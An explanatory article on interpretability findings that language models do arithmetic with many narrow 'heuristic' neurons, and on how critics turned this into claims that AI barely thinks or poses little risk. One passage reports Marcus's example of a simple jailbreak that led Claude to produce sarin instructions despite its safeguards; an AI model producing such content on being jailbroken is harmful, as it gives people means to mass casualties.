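# "Bag of heuristics" findings about AI models and the argument that AI competence is shallow

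## What does it mean to find heuristics inside a model?

A bag of heuristics is a mechanism in which many narrow rules each add a little to the scores of some answers, and the answer with the highest total wins. The phrase has become common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reported such a mechanism in language models that do arithmetic, and other researchers reported one in a small network that produces moves in the board game Othello. Journalists and critics have cited these reports as evidence that AI is barely thinking. Whether they are right depends on whether a system built from narrow rules has only shallow competence, which fails on problems unlike those in its training. The answer matters for judging what AI systems could come to do and how dangerous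 they could be.

### How a transformer gets from "47 + 35 =" to an answer

Most of the models in this debate are transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text in chunks called tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a sign or a number. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that Nikankin and colleagues studied closely, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "47 + 35 =" is four tokens and the answer, 82, is one. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass, meaning one run of the input through all the layers, and cannot write down the 2 before working out the tens.

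The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a shared state that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

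Attention heads and neurons both write to the tokens' streams. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Llama3-8B produces its answer at the "=" sign, whose vector starts with no information about 47 or 35, so a few heads have to copy the numbers there. Neurons then process the information at their own position. Each neuron has a stored pattern, and its activation measures how strongly the current stream matches that pattern. The neuron adds a second stored vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. For instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds makes numbers in that range more likely as answers.

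After the last layer the model converts the final stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from the likely ones. Because heads and neurons only ever add to the stream, the score of any candidate is itself a sum:

score of 82 ≈ push from the starting vector + pushes from all attention heads + pushes from all neurons

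(The equation is approximate because the model also rescales the residual stream along the way.) A transformer produces every output by adding up contributions, whatever method it uses, so finding many small contributions at the last step does not by itself rule out an orderly procedure in earlier layers.

Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, as Barez and colleagues explain. A label that fits a neuron on arithmetic prompts may therefore not fit it on other prompts.

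### Three ways to reach 82

The first possibility is memorisation, where training stored "82" as the answer to "47 + 35" and the model retrieves it. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Llama3-8B has about eight billion adjustable weights and there are only 501,501 additions of two whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000. But a model that only memorises would get the stored sums right and have to guess at any other, even if it had stored all the neighbouring ones.

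A general algorithm is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. Column addition is a familiar example. In 47 + 35, seven plus five is 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then four plus three plus the carried 1 is 8, which gives 82. The same steps work for 4,738 + 3,519, or for two numbers of a hundred digits each. When an algorithm is faulty, its errors tend to follow a pattern. A version of column addition that drops the carry gives 72 for 47 + 35 and 74 for 58 + 26, each 10 too low.

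The remaining option is a set of heuristics. A heuristic, in the sense that matters here, is a narrow rule that responds to one kind of input and pushes towards likely answers without computing the correct one by itself. Three invented rules are enough to show how a bag of them can add:

| Rule | 72 | 80 | 82 | 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits are 7 and 5: favour numbers ending in 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
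| One number in the forties, one in the thirties: favour 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum is somewhere near 81: favour 76 to 86 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

None of these rules contains the answer, but 82 is the only number that all three favour. The rule about last digits helps just as much with 17 + 65 or 207 + 345, so a model with a modest stock of such rules can solve sums that never appeared in its training, which a lookup table cannot do. A bag of heuristics should perform well where the rules overlap densely, produce near misses where they are thin (the right last digit with the wrong ten, say), and do poorly on numbers outside the ranges that the rules cover. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism they found between a robust algorithm and plain memorisation.

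*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes these systems as a "motley mix" in which stored answers, shallow rules and more principled procedures run side by side, sometimes reinforcing one another and sometimes drowning one another out. Finding one kind of mechanism in a model therefore doesn't show whether it also contains the others. Test scores don't show which ones a model uses either, at least on ordinary sums where all three would succeed, which is why researchers examine the model's internal workings.

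### Reading a fact from a model's activations

The probe is the oldest of the common tools. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. To find out where a sum becomes available in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues ran many additions through the model, recorded the residual stream at each layer, and trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer. The probes were highly accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

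A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the set-up, in which researchers train the probe separately after the model is finished, and the probe plays no part in what the model outputs. The probe may also have learned the task itself. One check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it still scores well, that kind of probe is good at memorising, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Simple linear probes tend to pass this check, while more complex ones tend to fail it.

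Experiments have found this gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that stood for the objects, but swapping those tokens for others no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

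### Changing the activations

To show that a model uses something, researchers have to intervene on the model's internals. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation with its value from another input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual method, which takes three runs. The model processes each of two inputs, then processes one of them again with an activation saved from the other. For example, Nikankin and colleagues saved activations from "21 + 17 =" and inserted them, one component at a time, while the model processed "226 − 68 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information that helps determine the answer.

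Patching can only pick up what differs between the two inputs. Comparing two additions will miss the parts of the model that detect the plus sign, because those parts are in the same state both times. A large effect also doesn't show what the component carries, which might be the answer, one of the operands, or an intermediate signal for a later layer.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers switch a component off, or set it to its average value over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. In the example of the three invented rules above, removing the last-digit rule leaves every number from 76 to 86 tied for first place, so that rule was clearly needed. Removing the rule about forties and thirties still leaves 82 in first place, even though that rule favored the right answer, because another rule makes up for its absence. A drop in performance after ablation is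 therefore evidence that a component matters, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't, especially in a mechanism made of many overlapping parts.

### From a circuit to a claim about heuristics

With these tools researchers try to isolate a circuit, a subset of a model's components that together carry out one task. They judge it by its faithfulness: how much of the model's behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues take the score of the correct answer, divide it by the highest score of any token, and compare three conditions:

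faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (whole model − everything ablated)

Suppose the measure is 1.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with every component ablated, and 0.9 with only the circuit left running. Faithfulness is then (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average across the four basic operations. This is a ratio of scores, so it does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of sums right. It also comes only from prompts that the full model had answered correctly, so it does not cover the model's mistakes.

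The number depends on choices that can look minor. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, the result varies with what researchers substitute for the ablated components (zeros, averages or values from other inputs), and a change of method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding techniques. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation may capture one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

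A more basic limit is that faithfulness shows which parts of the model produce its answers, but not how they compute them. A lookup table, a column-addition procedure and a bag of heuristics could each form a circuit with a perfect score.

To test whether a circuit consists of heuristics, researchers plot each neuron's activation over many pairs of numbers and look for a pattern they can name, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". They then ablate the neurons that fit the pattern. Finding a heuristic inside a model means that the named pattern describes when the neurons are active, and that removing them makes the model worse mainly on the sums the pattern covers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they drew up the list of patterns themselves, and that the model may divide up the problem differently.

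### Heuristics and world models

Much of the dispute about shallow competence is over whether AI systems have world models. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a stricter test for a limited kind of world model, one that covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read that state from the network's activations. The state must not be just as simple to read from the raw input, because then the network would have learned nothing, and it must not be a trivial part of the output that the task demands. The world model counts as causal only if the representation also affects what the network does.

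Their example of a causal one comes from a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

A program can behave flawlessly without meeting this standard. It could track a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every possible sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their test does allow a network with a world model to use heuristics. Having a world model depends on what the network represents, not how it computes, so narrow rules might build a representation of the world or draw on one. Li and colleagues suspect that many networks combine world models with heuristics, and they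 cite the Othello network as a likely case.

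## How did these findings become an argument that AI is barely thinking?

Much of the public argument goes back to two posts that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published in February 2025. She asked whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, have world models, and gave the evidence for bags of heuristics as one reason to doubt that they do. Ten weeks later Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, cited her posts in a column headlined *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All* (2025). The headline presents the question as settled, though Mitchell had written that one hypothesis lacked strong evidence.

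### What Mitchell argued

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) begins with older systems that had learned shortcuts. One network classified skin lesions accurately, but partly by treating a ruler in the photo as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photos. Another played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell then asks whether LLMs have learned similar shortcuts, only more numerous and detailed, or something closer to the models people use to understand the world.

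Mitchell's standard for a world model is demanding. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, an AI researcher at MIT, that runs from a lookup table to a simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator of gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell knew of little evidence that LLMs contain anything like the simulator. The test from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg checks only whether a network represents the current state of its world, so a network can pass it and still fall well short of Mitchell's standard.

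Othello-GPT is a small network trained on Othello moves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) recalls that the first study of it left her unimpressed because its complex probes might have worked out the board themselves. Neel Nanda and his collaborators then read the board from the network with simple linear probes, and showed that changing the network's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Mitchell and some colleagues tried to disprove this and failed. She accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation.

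Mitchell doubts that the representation is abstract. In 2024 a group of student researchers reported that the network works out the state of the board from many local rules, some of which contradict one another. She compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She adds that such a network could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. That example is weaker than it looks, because the network's vocabulary covers only the squares of an 8×8 board, so it could not name a move on the extra squares even if it ran a perfect algorithm.

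Mitchell hedges at each stage. The students called their account a conjecture, and she points out that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer reviewed it. She writes that LLMs are clearly less brittle than older systems, and that their remaining brittleness is "possibly" due to a similar reliance on heuristics. She adds that people probably use a mixture of world models and heuristics too. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for the claims that LLMs have abstract world models.

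### What the column added

| Question | Mitchell's posts | Mims's column |
|---|---|---|
| Do LLMs run on bags of heuristics? | Possibly | "We Now Know" in the headline, "it seems possible" where Mims reports Mitchell's view |
| How brittle are they? | Much less than older systems, but still brittle when a situation is new enough | They struggle even a little outside their training |
| How do people solve problems? | Probably with both world models and heuristics | By building world models |
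| What is the cause? | Perhaps too few constraints on memory and computation | Something "fundamentally limiting" in the architecture |
| What comes next? | Constraints and harder challenges might push models to think more abstractly | Performance "might be plateauing" |

Mims's text is more careful than the headline, which an editor probably wrote. He calls the systems undeniably impressive and closes with Andreas's view that understanding language models' limitations helps researchers improve them. He spoke to Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher at Harvard who had studied a model trained on driving directions through Manhattan. Vafa said the "bag of heuristics" idea "unlocked something" for him because it described what he and his colleagues had been seeing.

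But several of the column's claims go beyond the research it describes. Mitchell had written that large networks have room for huge collections of heuristics. Mims turned this into the reason the networks are large, saying they have to memorise endless rules of thumb. He also said they need so much data because they must see every possible combination of words, images and board positions to derive the rules. This can't be right, because Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and its moves are almost always legal. The claim also conflicts with the bag-of-heuristics account, since a model that had to see every combination would be a lookup table.

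The studies also don't establish the claim about architecture, because they examined only what particular networks had learned from particular training. They show that a transformer can end up with narrow rules, but not that it can't learn anything better. A study of one finished model also can't show whether AI progress is slowing, because that requires comparing models over time. Mims pointed to AI from different companies converging on the same level of performance as evidence of a plateau, but he offered this only as a possibility.

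Other outlets made a similar jump from small networks to AI in general. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* said that today's generative AIs "appear to learn" bags of heuristics instead of world models. Its examples, the Othello board and the Manhattan directions, both came from networks trained for one narrow task. The studies of arithmetic in general-purpose language models would have supported the claim better, although they cover only one skill.

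### Marcus's route to a similar verdict

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, reached a harsher conclusion without using the heuristics findings. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he argues that LLMs have no world models, which he defines as persistent, stable and updatable representations of some set of things. Such models are common in ordinary software. A chess program, for example, stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move.

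Marcus's main evidence is the mistakes LLMs make. In chess, they play the opening decently because their training data contain many openings, but they often falter mid-game and make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet it tried to make that move in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models, to make illegal moves within a few turns. Marcus concludes that LLMs never form proper world models of anything and that everything they do is mimicry.

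The illegal moves are good evidence that those models lost track of the board, but they are far from enough to support a claim about "anything". Marcus himself calls the Othello work the only solid result he has seen on the other side. He also counts it against LLMs that nobody can point to a database inside them, but the same was true of the board inside Othello-GPT until researchers trained probes to find it.

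### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these writings suggest an argument that runs as follows:

1. AI models work by applying many narrow rules.
2. Narrow rules do not generalise to cases unlike those in training.
3. So the competence of AI models is shallow.
4. So human-level AI is far off.
5. So we can dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe.

None of these writers asserts all five steps. In her 2025 posts, Mitchell treats steps 1 and 2 as a possible explanation for why LLMs are still brittle, and she does not forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Vafa supports the first two steps in the column, where he says that long lists of rules could explain much of why models struggle outside their training. Mims asserts the first three more or less outright. He attributes step 4 to others, writing that the results leave many people doubting that AI is anywhere close to human level.

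Marcus skips step 1 and argues for steps 3 and 4 from LLMs' lack of world models. He told Hoffmann in the interview *'Not on the Best Path'* that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". But he rejects step 5 and thinks the lack of world models makes LLMs dangerous. His example is a simple jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that led Claude to produce pages of instructions for making sarin, although its standing instructions forbade this. *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (The Star, 2025) reports that Marcus sat beside OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing in 2023, where both urged politicians to consider regulating AI.

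Apparently no one has published a defense of step 5 that rests on the findings about heuristics. Mims came closest in a second column, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon" (June 2025). The passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?* opens by reassuring readers, but its evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers tested how models perform on puzzles. The "anytime soon" in the column's title is also a claim about timing.

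Writers who do dismiss the risk of extinction give reasons that don't depend on whether models use narrow rules. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that intelligence is not a measurable quantity, that self-improvement runs into limits, and that computers have no goals of their own. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, which predates the heuristics findings, starts from the premise that LLMs are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board. Mitchell is also sceptical of the more dramatic warnings, and her objections don't depend on narrow rules either. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she objected that Friedman's talk of approaching superintelligence lacked scientific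 evidence, and that training data could explain his examples of chatbots with hidden agendas.

Step 5 needs a further premise, that only human-level AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader who has accepted the first four steps could easily accept the fifth without examining that premise. Step 4 also needs a further premise, that future systems will share the limits of present ones. People who worry about AI risk take step 4 seriously. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treats whether LLMs can reason in general as central to how soon human-level AI will come. It contrasts the AI researcher François Chollet, who held that the LLM approach is fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

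### Replies, and Mitchell's view in 2026

Some readers objected that the column judged AI by the wrong standard. In the Hacker News thread that uxhacker (2025) opened under the column's title, a reader called chii wrote that AI doesn't need to think as people do, only to get results at least as good. People once said that chess programs were "just" searching through possibilities, and now no human can beat them. This is a fair answer to "barely thinking" but a weaker one to step 2, because the rules of chess don't change halfway through a game.

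*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, published by LawrenceC in June 2025, is a fuller reply to Marcus and the Apple paper. One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. The Apple paper had found that accuracy fell to zero once the stack was tall enough. When LawrenceC reran the test with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens, gave the correct general procedure, and then produced a wrong answer in the required format. The model could also write a program to run the procedure, though it had failed to carry it out by hand.

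LawrenceC argues that any agent with limited computing power in a complicated world, including a person, will rely on heuristics, and that the important question is how well they generalise to the tasks we care about. On this view, step 1 is true, and step 2 is something to measure for each model and kind of task. LawrenceC also asks critics to explain why a limitation would survive researchers' efforts to remove it, which neither Mims nor Marcus does in any detail. LawrenceC acknowledges that LLMs have serious weaknesses, including unreliability and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt.

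Mitchell has kept her main doubt since then. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that a system needs something like a collection of world models to deal with novelty, and that she did not think LLMs had this capacity yet. Three months later, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argued from how models behave rather than how they work inside. She writes that the same systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can fail at simple school problems, and that researchers at Apple found models did substantially worse on a word problem when it included an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis being rather small. She concludes that whatever world models AI systems may have "are not like ours", which is a much weaker claim than that they barely think.

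By the summer Mitchell was less sure how to test step 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her that about five years earlier she had said these machines could not transfer their brilliance to any domain beyond the one they had trained on. An AI model had since solved the unit distance problem, an old question of Paul Erdős's, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell called this creative, and said she did not know how to talk about transfer when a system has trained on everything, especially in mathematics. Step 2 predicts failure on cases unlike those in training, so checking it requires knowing what the training contained, and Mitchell pointed out that we don't know this for the leading models.

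## How do language models add and subtract with many narrow rules?

Step 1 of that argument is that AI models work by applying many narrow rules. The main evidence for this from general-purpose language models is an arithmetic study that Nikankin and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

### The models and the calculations

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no further training on arithmetic, because they wanted to see what ordinary training produces. Each prompt was a bare calculation such as "226 − 68 =", with no solved examples before it and both numbers between 0 and 300. The answer had to fit into one token, which ruled out negative answers and answers above 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. Division meant whole-number division, so the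 right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11.

The models differed enormously in how often they got such calculations right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models' division scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the divisions in the test have the answer 0.

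For each operation, the researchers used 100 calculations that a model answered correctly to find its circuit, and another 100 to test it. The account of subtraction in Pythia-6.9B therefore covers only the calculations that the model gets right, which are one in 25. Llama3-8B, which they analysed most closely, is a much better test.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Llama3-8B starts by processing each number separately. Neurons in the first layer add facts about a number to its residual stream. One is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8.

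Three attention heads then copy this information to the "=" sign, one from the first number, one from the second and one from the minus sign. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from passing anything into those three positions, the circuit worked as well as before. Each head therefore carries information about its own token only, and the model first combines information about 226 and 68 at the "=" sign, about halfway through its 32 layers. Addition, subtraction and division each need three more heads, while multiplication needs 17 more. The circuit still explains multiplication least well, with a faithfulness of 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 for the other operations.

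From layer 16 onwards, neurons at the "=" sign raise the scores of possible answers. The researchers patched these neurons one at a time and found that very few have a large effect. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 across 16 layers. The operations use partly different neurons. On average, the neurons that two operations share make up 54% of their combined set, so about 70% of the neurons for one also serve the other. Nikankin and colleagues' estimate that roughly 45% are unique to each operation therefore looks too high.

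The layer 24 neuron described earlier, which boosts results between 150 and 180, is one of the neurons that contribute to 158. Suppose a second neuron boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results with a 5 in the tens place. Numbers such as 155, 168 and 258 would then each get a boost from two neurons, but only 158 would get a boost from all three. The real model uses many more neurons, and their boosts differ in strength.

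Some rules don't directly favour an answer. For example, the calculation also fits a rule for cases where the first number is even, but the fact that 226 is even doesn't favour any answer until the model combines it with a fact about 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of rule an indirect heuristic.

To tell direct from indirect heuristics, the researchers converted the vector that each neuron adds to the stream into scores for the number tokens. In a direct heuristic, the neuron responds to both numbers together and its vector favours the matching results. In an indirect one, it responds to a single number, and its vector often favours tokens with no obvious connection to the calculation. For example, one neuron that responds to small numbers in additions most favours 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think such vectors carry information for later neurons to use.

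### Five types of rule

After inspecting many activation patterns by eye, the researchers defined five types of rule:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder when divided | Multiplications with a result divisible by 13; favours 585, 936 and 546 |
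| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result; favours 164, 163 and 464 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself; favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions with the answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Range, modulo and digit-pattern rules can apply to either of the numbers in the calculation or to the result.

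A program then compared every neuron with every rule. Suppose a rule covers 5,000 calculations. The program finds the 5,000 calculations on which the neuron is most active, and matches the neuron to the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of them, or 3,000. For direct heuristics, it also takes into account how strongly the neuron's vector favours the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule, and many matched several. For example, the addition neuron that most favours 254, 255 and 253 matched the rules for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place.

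The 91% figure depends on how many rules are on the list. Modulo rules alone come in 83 versions for each number they can apply to, and the researchers chose the 60% threshold after estimating by hand how many false matches it let through. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same matching with a much shorter list, containing only rules about single digits of the result, and could label only 66 of the 320 neurons that mattered most for addition. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used the longer list and could label 94% to 100% of the neurons that Llama3-8B uses for addition, subtraction and multiplication whether the problem is written in symbols, code or words.

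Naganna and colleagues' counts for addition in Llama3-8B show that roughly four-fifths of the rule labels describe the result, and only a fifth describe the numbers being added. The prompt doesn't contain the result, so a neuron can respond to "the result lies between 150 and 180" only if it, or something before it, has worked out roughly what 226 − 68 is. The label doesn't explain how the model did that calculation.

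Other researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap. Nikankin and colleagues discuss evidence for Fourier features, which represent a number as positions on circles of different periods. They regard these features as part of a more complex mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of the rules may be fragments of circuits that work digit by digit.

### Switching the rules off

For each rule, the researchers took 100 calculations it covers and 100 it doesn't, and set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the calculations the rule covers, and by less on the others.

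So the model still got about two-thirds of the affected calculations right. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons don't respond to every calculation their rule should cover, so removing them changes nothing in those cases. Second, other rules can make up for the missing one, as with the invented rules for 47 + 35.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct answer in each calculation to list the rules that should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The effect was stronger in the Llama models than in the two older models, but switching off the 25 best-matching neurons per layer still brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, one of the older models.

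This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm, because the method uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. Removing the neurons that push up 158 would spoil the answer to 226 − 68 even if an algorithm had already computed 158 and those neurons only passed it to the output.

Du and colleagues first confirmed that they had identified the neurons Llama3-8B uses for addition. Zeroing 320 of them cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. To change its answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most closely tied to results ending in 6, then set the 50 most closely tied to results ending in 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7.

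Across all pairs of digits, the last digit changed as intended in 81% of cases, and the tens digit in 68%. This is the best evidence that these neurons do what their labels describe, because random damage would rarely produce the exact error the researchers had picked in advance. Success varied by digit pair, however, and turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95% of the time, but turning it into a 4 worked only 30%.

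### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these errors happen because too few of the model's heuristics cover those calculations. They compared 50 calculations that the model had got right with 50 that it had got wrong. The wrong ones had more associated neurons on average.

The researchers then added up how strongly all the rule neurons promoted the correct answer. The total was slightly lower when the model was wrong. They conclude that the bag of heuristics fails mainly because its rules promote the correct answer too weakly. For example, a neuron that detects an even first number might respond to most such calculations but not to 226 − 68, or its vector might do little to promote 158 in particular.

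This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The difference was small, and the analysis measured only how strongly the rules raised the correct answer's score. A model makes an error when another number scores higher, which can happen even if the rules raise the correct answer's score a lot. Extra rules might even do harm if they also raise the scores of neighbouring numbers. The experiment is evidence against the simplest account, that models make errors on problems their rules don't cover, but it doesn't show how wrong numbers end up with the highest score.

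### How the rules form during training

A model might start with rules of thumb and later replace them with something better, or the other way round. To find out, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They examined it every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

The model learned the rules gradually during training. At each checkpoint, neurons that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule neurons. The remaining rules lost their role as training went on. Switching off 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the model seems to have depended on such neurons throughout. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to have another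 mechanism based on an algorithm.

The choice of model is a limitation, though Pythia-6.9B was more or less the only option because the others had no public checkpoints. By the end of training, it could solve 30% of addition problems and 4% of subtraction problems. Its training history shows how a model became bad at arithmetic, but not whether a model that goes on to master subtraction keeps, refines or replaces its early rules.

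### Does better arithmetic need a new architecture?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that improving models' mathematics "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures", and that adjusting the activations of a trained model may not be enough. They suspect that models learn simple strategies early in training and then keep reinforcing them.

*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* independently supports the claim about training. It reports that models learning to multiply long numbers master the first and last digits of the answer quickly but struggle with the middle ones. The easy digits are those a model can predict from the fewest input tokens. The models start with these shortcuts and add more complex patterns as training continues. They don't learn the general procedure for multiplication, but their patterns keep improving with more training.

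The part about architecture is harder to defend. Llama3-70B, which belongs to the same family as Llama3-8B, scored 99% on multiplication, compared with 84% for the smaller model, and its neurons fit the same kinds of rule. It was worse at division, so the larger model did not improve on every operation. Still, the researchers suggest that its size and more modern training may have produced a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. They did not test numbers above 300, where a general algorithm should have its biggest advantage.

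The researchers acknowledge two limits that also weaken the conclusion. One is that they made their list of rule types by hand. The 9% of neurons that matched nothing on the list had patterns that nobody could clearly identify. Those neurons might follow other rules, or they might belong to a mechanism that the list cannot describe.

The other limit is how the model reads numbers. Column addition handles one digit at a time, but Llama3-8B reads 226 as a single token and has to learn from its training data that the number ends in 6. Nikankin and colleagues say the same analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that read digits separately. The model also couldn't write out its steps in this set-up. Splitting numbers into digits or letting a model write out its steps would be a much smaller change than a new architecture.

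### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

A study of a different task bears on both points. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two lengths or masses is larger. The comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m is hard because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the correct rule is a sum of two differences:

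margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

On a base-10 log scale, 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96 and a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm by a small margin. The models did well when the margin was large, but their accuracy dropped sharply as it approached zero. This held for metric and imperial units and for every model tested.

Sasaki and colleagues then looked for the simplest way to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest model in the study, the exact margin between the two lengths explained 69% of the variation in its preferences. Two coarse cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. In the close cases, the exact margin explained 2% and the coarse cues explained 76%. A model that accurately converted both lengths to metres before comparing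 them should not show this pattern.

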